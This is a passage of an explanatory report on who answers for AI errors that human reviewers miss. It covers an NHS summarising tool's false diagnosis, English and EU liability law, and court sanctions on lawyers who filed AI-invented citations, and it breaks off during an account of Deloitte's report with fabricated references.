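# Who answers for AI errors when people review the work

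## Who can be held to account when a person checks an AI's work

Organisations that use AI systems for work with serious consequences usually ask a person to check the output. A lawyer reads the court filing that a chatbot drafted, a radiologist looks again at a scan that software has marked, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. Regulators call this human oversight. In this report, the reviewer is the person who checks, approves or supervises the work, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system (often the reviewer's employer), and the developer is the company that builds or sells it. Some errors still get past the reviewer, and someone may then have to pay, face discipline or lose standing. Whether these penalties make future errors less likely is a separate question from who deserves the blame.

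### A false diagnosis in London

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, though he had never had the disease. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they went through his record. They found summaries from Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health supplies to medical practices. The false entry dated from about the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it omitted the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with doses. It also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, "Health City".

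Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a medical summariser, who prepares such entries for patients' records, had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but then got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that a human must review every document before the practice files it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that these errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

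Several parties could answer for the false entry. The summariser saved it. A supervisor at the practice presumably decided how much work the summariser had to get through and with what training. The practice, as deployer, chose the tool, which Anima Health developed. Other companies may also have contributed to the tool. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, lists the kinds of firm that can be involved in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*. They include data suppliers, builders of general-purpose models, firms that adapt those models and firms that write the surrounding software, possibly all in different countries. An insurer may end up paying even though it did nothing wrong, because it sold one of the others a policy.

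The patient and a nurse caught the error, though neither had the job of checking Annie's work. That may be common. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, has warned that AI tools for transcribing consultations get drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients are often the ones who notice, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One patient was led to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because the software had dropped the word "null" from the test result.

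### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Someone is morally responsible for an error when it is fair to trace it to what they did or failed to do, and perhaps to think worse of them for it. Someone is accountable when they must explain their conduct to somebody who can impose consequences, as a doctor must to a medical regulator. Someone is liable when they have a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a legal penalty.

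In the London case, responsibility, accountability and liability do not all fall on the same party. The summariser looks at least partly responsible and is accountable to the practice, but would probably never have to pay a patient. Anima Health did not account for itself to a journalist, but a court might still find it liable if a similar error did real damage.

### What an injured person has to prove

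Most claims over a professional's mistake are for negligence, which is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in that role would take. For example, a summariser would be negligent if they filed a summary unread and a patient got the wrong drug and fell ill as a result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, its reading of how existing English law applies to unintended harm from AI. It does not bind the courts, though judges will probably consult it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss.

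Courts judge a professional's conduct against a required level of care, called the standard of care. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the professional did, and whether that opinion is logical. A pharmacist who checks a dose as carefully as competent colleagues would has met the standard even if the dose turns out to be wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that reviewers who fail to oversee an AI system's outputs are likely to be negligent, and that failing to use AI could be negligent too. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours.

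Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that its employees commit at work. If the summariser's carelessness injures a patient, the patient can claim against the practice, which has more money than the summariser. Some organisations have a stricter, "non-delegable" duty to protect particular people. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks an NHS Trust, the public body that runs hospitals, could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The Trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

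Strict liability applies regardless of fault. The keeper of a tiger in England must pay for the injuries it causes, however secure the cage was. Product liability, a producer's liability for harm from a defective product, is strict in Britain and the European Union. If a defect makes a kettle explode, the injured buyer does not have to show that the factory was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 fits AI badly because it was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co think that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product, but that a chatbot a clinician consults might not.

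That distinction matters most when the reviewer has acted reasonably. If a clinician reasonably relies on a tool that is wrong and the patient is harmed, the clinician has not been negligent, so the patient has to claim against the developer instead. In the Taskforce's view, the maker of a specialised scan-reading application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect and to cause harm. The case against a company that relies on reviewers to catch errors is therefore stronger when reviewers are less able to catch them. The maker of a general-purpose model is further from the patient and much less likely to owe a duty of care.

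Legislators are moving to increase developers' liability. The EU's new product liability directive holds manufacturers liable for defective products, including AI and other software, regardless of fault (Inside Privacy). It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (Product Law Perspective, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027, proposes counting software and AI systems as products. The final report is due in late 2027, so any change in British law is some way off.

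### Why nobody can sue the AI system

An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, owe duties, or sue and be sued in its own name. Annie has no money to pay damages and no licence for a regulator to suspend. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong by another legal person. A deployer therefore cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, although it can be for an employee who misuses one.

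The law could change this by giving AI systems legal personality, which companies, some Indian temples and a river in New Zealand already have. The Law Commission considered this option. It could fill gaps where nobody else is liable, but developers might use the systems to shield themselves from claims, and suing a system would be pointless unless it had money of its own. In 2025 the Commission doubted that any existing system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

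Some American states already have laws denying AI legal personhood, consciousness or moral status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates these laws to 2022 in Idaho, 2023 in North Dakota and 2024 in Utah, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee. California's more practical *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

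### What can happen to the people and companies involved

The law of negligence exists to compensate victims, and the cost tends to pass from the reviewer to the employer and then to the employer's insurer. Clyde & Co warn insurers about "silent AI", losses from AI-assisted decisions that a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. Insurance is good for the victim, but an insured reviewer may bear very little of the payment and so have less reason to check carefully.

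Professional discipline still applies to the individual. A regulator or professional body can reprimand, suspend or strike off its members, and an employer can dismiss any employee. They can impose these sanctions even if no injured person brings a claim. The Law Commission considers that a lawyer who puts misleading material before a court by relying too heavily on AI will almost certainly breach professional rules, whether or not the client loses money.

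A firm can lose business or reputation without any legal process, when clients leave or a newspaper names it. This mainly affects firms with an established reputation and customers who can switch to another provider. A patient registered with a local practice has less choice than a company hiring consultants.

Criminal punishment is the rarest form of accountability, because prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt and most offences require a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without any human check and starts making false claims because they bring in more agreements. Nobody at the company read the messages, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company knew they were false. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that the company saw the risk and unreasonably took it. The Commission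 does not say so, but if the company had employed a reviewer, that person could have known the claims were false, and prosecutors would have had someone to charge. American prosecutors did charge the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Nolan's article mentions no consequences of these kinds in the London case. The false entry caused a worried evening and a wasted letter, which is hardly enough to sue over. But the same entry could have misled a doctor in an emergency, and the carelessness would have been no greater.

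### The arithmetic of review

How many errors survive depends on two numbers. One is the AI system's own error rate. The other is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. (The London summariser found the error but did not correct it, so the case counts as a miss.) The share of items still wrong after review is the residual error rate:

residual error rate = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

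Take 10,000 documents. An AI system that gets 2% of them wrong makes 200 errors, and what is left depends on the reviewer.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors before review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 20 |
| 2% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2% | no review | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 50 | 25 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors therefore reduces them as much as a tenfold improvement in the software would. The reviewer is also expensive, since catching those 180 errors means reading 9,800 documents that were fine. The other 20 wrong documents still go out with the reviewer's approval. The reviewer may well have met the standard of care, in which case the people affected by those 20 documents have no negligence claim against the reviewer.

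In the formula, the effect of a penalty also depends on who bears it. Punishing a reviewer can only raise the catch rate. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to lower the AI's error rate. The deployer can affect both rates, because it picks the tool and decides how many documents the reviewer must check an hour.

The formula is crude. It counts a wrong postcode and an invented heart condition as one error each, and it ignores correct entries that a reviewer makes wrong. It also treats the catch rate as independent of the AI's error rate, which is probably false, so the last row of the table changes both. If the software makes a quarter as many errors but the reviewer relaxes and catches 50% of them instead of 90%, more errors get through than before.

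### Automation bias

Reviewers seem prone to relax. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Law Commission distinguishes it from automation complacency, in which an operator comes to assume an improving system is infallible and stops actively monitoring it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe monitoring as the part of a supervisor's job that is hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. If this is right, a deployer who answers every error with "a human checks it" is relying on a check that catches fewer errors over time.

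The main reply is that people who are prone to this bias can still resist it. The Law Commission is unsympathetic to lawyers who cite cases that do not exist, because looking up a case is not difficult. This reply is persuasive where the reviewer has a quick, independent way to find the truth. It is weaker for a clinician reading a scan, who may have only their own judgement to compare with the machine's, and who may be right to defer if the machine is usually better. Experimenters have directly tested whether the threat of consequences makes reviewers less prone to the bias.

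### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the position of a reviewer who is blamed even when the bias is strong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined high-profile accidents in automated systems and the press coverage of them, and argued that responsibility may fall on a human who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a description of one of Elish's sessions by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

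Research on industrial disasters lends this some support. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents usually have several contributing causes and can happen when every component works to specification. They cite a series of fatal accidents involving Boeing's 737 MAX-8. "Pilot error" would be a poor description of those accidents, because pilots had not learned of key differences in a new subsystem beforehand.

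One objection to Elish is that the law often does the opposite of what she fears, since vicarious liability and non-delegable duties make the organisation pay rather than the operator. This answers the worry about money but not about blame, because the NHS still publicly blamed human error in the London case. Her concept also fits only people who lacked control, and a lawyer with an afternoon to check six citations had control. It is harder to say whether the summariser did, because Nolan does not report how many documents that person had to process or how easily the software let someone save the wrong version.

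### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person takes the blame, but Matthias had argued earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that there may be no one who can fairly be blamed. He starts from the traditional view that a machine's manufacturer or operator answers for what it does. Machines that learn, he argues, behave in ways that neither can predict, even in principle. It would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee, so he concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

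The Law Commission replies that negligence does not require anyone to predict the exact mechanism of an accident, only to foresee the kind of harm. Its example is a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. It is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child, however unlikely that is and however well the maker tested it. But a maker who took every reasonable precaution has still not been negligent, so the family may get nothing. The Commission answers that plenty of harm goes uncompensated without any AI involved, and that the issue is whether a particular gap in compensation is tolerable. A legislature can close such a gap by imposing strict liability.

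It cannot make anyone blameworthy, and Matthias was concerned with blame as much as money. Baum and colleagues propose something in between, strict moral answerability, under which whoever had the chance to take precautions beforehand owes an explanation afterwards, whether or not they were at fault. By that standard, the practice in the London case would have owed a fuller explanation than "human error", and Anima Health's silence would itself be a failing.

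## Lawyers who filed court papers with invented citations

Lawyers who fail to catch an AI system's mistake can lose money, clients and occasionally their licence. Courts publish their decisions, so the record of who was penalised is unusually full. The typical mistake is a fabricated citation, which is an AI system's reference to a source that does not exist. A lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument, pastes them into a brief (the written argument to the court) and files it without looking them up.

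If accountability makes reviewers careful anywhere, it ought to do so in court filings. Lawyers have a clear, long-standing duty to check their citations, and a named lawyer signs each filing. Looking up a case takes minutes, and the other side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

### The duty to check

In American federal courts, the duty to check court papers comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. A lawyer who honestly believes the arguments are sound but did not check them still breaks the rule. The judge can sanction the lawyer and, except in exceptional circumstances, must hold the law firm jointly responsible. The sanction may go no further than needed to deter the same conduct. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025),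 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama quoted the Supreme Court's description of the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable". A lawyer can ask a colleague to check the paper, but remains responsible if the colleague does not.

The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adapted. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies them to generative AI. According to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a guide to 19 American cases from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the Association said that lawyers should carefully review any AI output they use in court, and that managers must set policies and supervise their staff. The Association did not say how much checking is enough, because that depends on the tool and the task.

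The duty is the same whether or not an AI system was involved. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court addressed a brief that cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without determining where the citations came from.

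### Mata v. Avianca

The first case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a man's personal injury suit against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database, records that the man's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the man's lawyers stood by the citations and handed over what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

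On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because of how they had behaved after the citations were challenged. The sum was small compared with the cost of a federal lawsuit, and the publicity was probably the worse punishment.

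One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Asking the tool that made an error to check for it is a weak review, and asking a different tool may be no better. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts, ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed them without reading the result. Vaquill records that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000. Current systems would probably be better at checking citations and quotations, especially with access to a database of real cases.

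### Who checked in Johnson v. Dunn

Butler Snow, a large law firm, was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner, Jefferson Dunn, in a lawsuit brought by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added the citations it gave him without looking any of them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then filed the motions. William Lunsford led the practice group, and his name was on both motions. He had not read the first, and he skimmed the second before replying that he had no changes. Johnson's lawyers found five bad citations.

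Cranford said he did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. Lunsford said he expected whoever added a case to have verified it. Reeves, who had added these citations, admitted that he had broken a firm policy requiring a full check. All three lawyers were responsible for the motions, but none of them looked up any of the cases. Extra reviewers catch more errors only if they do not each assume that someone else has checked.

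Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can take away a lawyer's licence. She also ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. Reeves had hoped to take the punishment alone. Manasco answered that even a spot check by Cranford would have exposed the problem, and that Lunsford's seniority made his indifference worse. She did not sanction two other Butler Snow lawyers, who each had their name on one motion but took no part in writing or reviewing it.

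Cranford followed his group's custom and the error came from his boss, but he was hardly in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. He had a good research database and could have spent ten minutes using it to check the citations before he signed.

The firm avoided sanctions for a technical reason. Both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something close to it. She found no bad faith by the firm, because Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented output in June 2023 and restricted the use of these tools. If the same five citations had appeared in another type of motion, the firm would have had to show exceptional circumstances to avoid sharing responsibility under Rule 11, and it might well have been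 sanctioned.

Butler Snow paid for a review by a second firm, Morgan Lewis, where 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. The state of Alabama kept Lunsford as its "counsel of choice". Manasco observed that reprimands and modest fines have little effect on a lawyer whose client learns of the misconduct and stays.

### How the cost is divided

Judges tend to impose the largest fines on the person who used the AI system and smaller ones on people who signed without reading. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited cases that did not exist. The two lawyers who had relied on AI came from outside the district and had only temporary permission to appear. Vaquill reports that the court revoked that permission, barred them for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. The court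 also removed their local colleagues, who had neither drafted nor reviewed the filings, from the case and fined them $1,000 each. Opposing lawyers are usually the best check on a brief, but in *Withers* they had made the same mistake.

Both local lawyers lost a client's case over work they had not seen. The penalty makes sense, though it may seem harsh, because a local lawyer whose name is on a filing is supposed to answer for it. If the court had excused them, any firm could have used a local lawyer who signed filings without knowing what was in them and faced no risk for doing so.

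In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed defence lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel, a research product built for lawyers, to draft two briefs for a federal appeal. Every case in them was real, but three quotations were invented and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. He had left staff to supervise the output. The Sixth Circuit appeals court accepted that he had answered promptly and honestly, but still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him as counsel and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar. It warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

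Other evidence supports that warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools still made errors 17% to 33% of the time, though the researchers tested versions that are now old. Yet no developer paid anything in any of the 19 matters on Vaquill's list. A court hearing a sanctions motion deals with the lawyer who certified the brief, and the software's seller did not certify it.

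The largest sum on the list comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon, where three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed fabricated quotations to eight real authorities. The court charged $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each of the eight authorities falsely quoted.

| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| 15 nonexistent cases at $500 | $7,500 |
| Fabricated quotations at $1,000 | $8,000 |
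| The other side's legal fees | $94,704.38 |
| Total | $110,204.38 |

Only 14% of the total was a penalty. The rest compensated the opponents, so it depended on how much they had spent on lawyers and only loosely on how carelessly the brief was written. A lawyer deciding whether to check a citation could not have predicted that amount.

The court also dismissed the claims for good, so the client lost the case. Clients often suffer this kind of harm. In *Prososki v. Regan* (2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal because of the brief supporting it, and in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, it struck out the arguments that relied on the fictitious cases. A client can sue the lawyer for negligence, but would have to prove that the lost argument had merit. Clients are badly placed to prevent these errors, since they hired a lawyer because they could not judge the law themselves.

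### Candour after discovery

Judges give great weight to how a lawyer responds once someone has spotted the error. The five cases below, all from Vaquill's list, run roughly from the most candid response to the least.

| Matter | Problem in the filing | Response | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | Eight nonexistent cases | Withdrew the motions and admitted using AI | Removal and $3,000 for the drafter; $1,000 for each of two signers |
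| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements | Did not mention AI in the first reply | $2,500 |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Incorrect or fictitious cases | Blamed an intern, then confessed six days later | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Multiple nonexistent cases | Called the errors typographical; one lawyer denied AI use three times | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
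| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) | Over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | Refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 each, the opponents' fees on appeal and double costs |

The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both wrote that more openness could have earned a lighter sanction. But candid lawyers were not always treated more lightly. The evasive lawyer in *Fletcher* paid less than the candid drafter in *Wadsworth*, and the lawyers in *Johnson* admitted everything within days and still lost the case. The harshest sanctions went to people who lied or stonewalled, some of whom had a history of misconduct. One of the two lawyers in *Whiting* was already under a five-year suspension from a federal trial court for lying to it.

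Rewarding candour makes sense once a false brief is before the court, because a quick confession avoids an investigation. It does less to make lawyers check their citations before filing, since a lawyer who skips the check and plans to apologise if anyone notices risks only a lighter penalty. Courts could correct for this by raising the penalty for everyone, as Manasco did, while still reducing it for lawyers who are honest.

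The Ohio Supreme Court suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson on 24 November 2026 in a case that involved a lack of candour and much other misconduct. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a brief in a lawsuit against the city cited four nonexistent cases. A federal judge told Wilson to produce them, and she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases, and she did not admit using AI until the judge asked.

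The judge ordered Wilson to pay $7,500. She agreed to instalments of $250 a month but had not paid any by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. Her indefinite suspension is among the heaviest sanctions in any of these cases, but it was not for the four fake citations alone. The complaint covered five client matters, and Wilson owed more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it to a couple who had won a malpractice claim over a roofing dispute. For a lawyer who wants to keep practising, a suspension has more effect than a fine she does not pay.

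### When the judge is the reviewer

Judges sign work that other people have drafted, just as Cranford and Lunsford did. Law clerks write first drafts of opinions, and many American trial judges ask the winning side to prepare the order. In *Payne v. State*, a 2026 Georgia case, invented authorities passed from a prosecutor into a judge's order. The other side can attack an invented case in a brief, but once the case is in an order, it carries the court's authority. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn's Stanford analysis from October 2025, had already listed keeping lawyers' nonexistent cases out of judicial opinions among the burdens on courts.

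The prosecutor in such a case can face the same sanctions as any other lawyer, but the judge cannot, because Rule 11 applies only to lawyers and people who represent themselves. American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, however careless, and disciplinary bodies usually leave legal mistakes to the appeal courts. An appeal court can throw out the order, which embarrasses the judge and delays the parties by months.

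In 2025, two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out errors in it. That October they told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that staff had used AI tools and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Both said they had tightened their procedures. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit had treated a lawyer's reliance on staff as a failure in itself, and he lost his fee.

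Judges are treated differently for a good reason. They need to be able to rule against powerful people without fear of being sued, and the losing side can appeal. But an appeal corrects the error only if the losing side notices that the cited case is fake and can afford to appeal. If personal penalties are what make reviewers careful, judges have less reason than lawyers to look up the cases in a draft. Most judges probably check anyway, out of professional pride and because they dislike being reversed.

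### What the counts measure

Charlotin's database is the main evidence on how common these errors are. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track fakes that nobody caught. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his worldwide total as 712 at the end of December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave it as 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

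Vaquill counted 4 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The 2026 decisions came at more than twice the 2025 rate.

Most of these lawyers received no heavy penalty. Of 587 American entries involving a lawyer, Charlotin had marked 116 as leading to a professional sanction, and 158 listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. More than half of the entries record neither. Some of those entries are only warnings, and the outcome fields are incomplete.

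Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to early October 2025 and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such firms dominate the American profession, so this does not prove that their lawyers are more careless. But they do have fewer colleagues to read a draft and sometimes, as in *Mata*, poorer research tools. Johnson's opponents, however, had plenty of colleagues and good research tools.

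The worldwide numbers have recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Part of this decline probably appears only because Charlotin finds many decisions late. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from his current total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but at the end of 2025 he knew of only 712. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably rise in the same way. Some of the decline is probably real, though, because his total has been growing more slowly, by about five cases a day between mid-May and 10 October and by between three and four a day in the six weeks after that.

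### Whether the counts show that sanctions fail

Several judges have concluded that small penalties do not work. Manasco wrote that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Other courts have imposed heavier sanctions. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge in Massachusetts who barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

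The judges are right that sanctions have not stopped the problem. Whether sanctions have reduced it is harder to say, because the number of decisions depends on three things:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × chance that a court notices and writes about it

Sanctions are meant to lower the second, but the first and third have both grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who spend a summer at a firm, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026. Detection has surely improved too, since litigators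 now know to look up strange citations.

Decisions rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, from 14 to 207. Whether lawyers became more careless depends on how many more AI-assisted papers they filed and how much better courts got at catching fakes, and nobody knows either number. Suppose, for illustration, that filings rose tenfold and courts became twice as likely to catch a fake. Decisions would then have risen twentyfold if lawyers had been as careless as before, so the smaller actual rise would mean that the share of bad filings fell by about a quarter. If filings rose only fivefold and detection still doubled, the same 207 decisions would mean that lawyers had become more careless.

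The recent decline does not prove that sanctions work either. Some courts became much harsher in the first half of 2026, which may have helped, but AI systems also improved, and Charlotin mainly credits the better models and tools. A count of the errors that got past review does not show whether AI systems made errors less often or reviewers caught a larger share of them.

Repeat offenders are a more direct test of deterrence, because they have already been penalized. One lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case, was sanctioned in 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations and again in 2026 for a mis-cited case. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and even that number overstates the failures of deterrence. One of the five accounted for four cases within 30 days, and he may well have filed the later briefs before he was punished for the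 first.

A penalty also works only if the lawyer thinks of it at the right moment. Reeves knew his firm's policy, had read its warnings, and had a great deal to lose as a partner, but he seems not to have expected the citations to be false. If that is typical, doubling the fine would change little, because a lawyer who sees almost no risk will give little weight to a fine of any size. Making detection more certain might do more.

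Checking citations would also be cheap. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers software that checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in its records and flags those it cannot find. A court could run it on each brief as it arrives, and lawyers who knew this would have good reason to run it first. Researchers could run it on a random sample of old filings and finally measure how the share that cite nonexistent cases has changed.

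That would leave the errors in *Farris*, where every case was real. Someone has to read the case to find an invented quotation or a misstated ruling. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up. Opponents are the best check in litigation because they have every reason to report a fake case, but they have no reason to report a needless concession, so the client may never learn what went wrong.

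### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves file more invented citations than lawyers do, or at least courts write about their invented citations more often. They are a rough comparison group for lawyers because they have no licence to lose and no firm to discipline them, although a court can fine them or dismiss their case. If professional discipline had a strong effect, cases involving lawyers should have grown much more slowly than cases involving people who represent themselves. Pfefferkorn and Vaquill counted the American entries in Charlotin's database a year apart.

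| American entries | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 | 5.1 times |
| Self-represented people | 160 | 885 | 5.5 times |

The two groups grew at almost the same rate. This suggests that the same causes, most likely wider use of AI and closer attention from courts, drove both increases, and that the threat to a lawyer's career made no dramatic difference over that year. The evidence is weak, because AI use may have spread at different speeds in the two groups, and the two counts sorted the entries slightly differently. The comparison also covers only one year's change, and the database cannot show whether lawyers were far more careful per filing all along.

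Lawyers and people who represent themselves face quite different consequences. In Charlotin's early entries, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs, while an Australian court dismissed a man's appeal as meritless but imposed no further penalty. A self-represented person is both the reviewer who missed the error and the client who suffers from it. The prospect of losing their own case gives them a very strong incentive to check, but many have no legal training and may not know that a chatbot can invent a judgment.

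## Consulting firms that published invented references

Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist break court rules and can lose their licence. Management consultants need no licence, so a consulting firm that makes the same mistake mainly risks its fee, its future contracts and its reputation. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) also sell consulting, and all four have published reports with invented or badly garbled references.

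### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000 to review whether the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients worked as intended and followed the law. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025, and the department published it online.

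Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read Deloitte's report and noticed that it cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, that he had never heard of. It was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", he told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday (2025). He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) list some of them, including two nonexistent books by Crawford, a journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not seem to exist, and a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. Deloitte had also attributed invented words to a federal judge. Rudge thought this was the worst error, because the government was relying on Deloitte to tell it whether it was complying with the law.

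Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. When the review was almost finished, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations in the right style. They even gave the tool a full list of the real sources. Both jobs looked clerical, which may be why nobody checked the results closely. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

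### What Deloitte disclosed, and when

Deloitte's account changed over the eight weeks after a journalist first asked about the references, on 22 August 2025.

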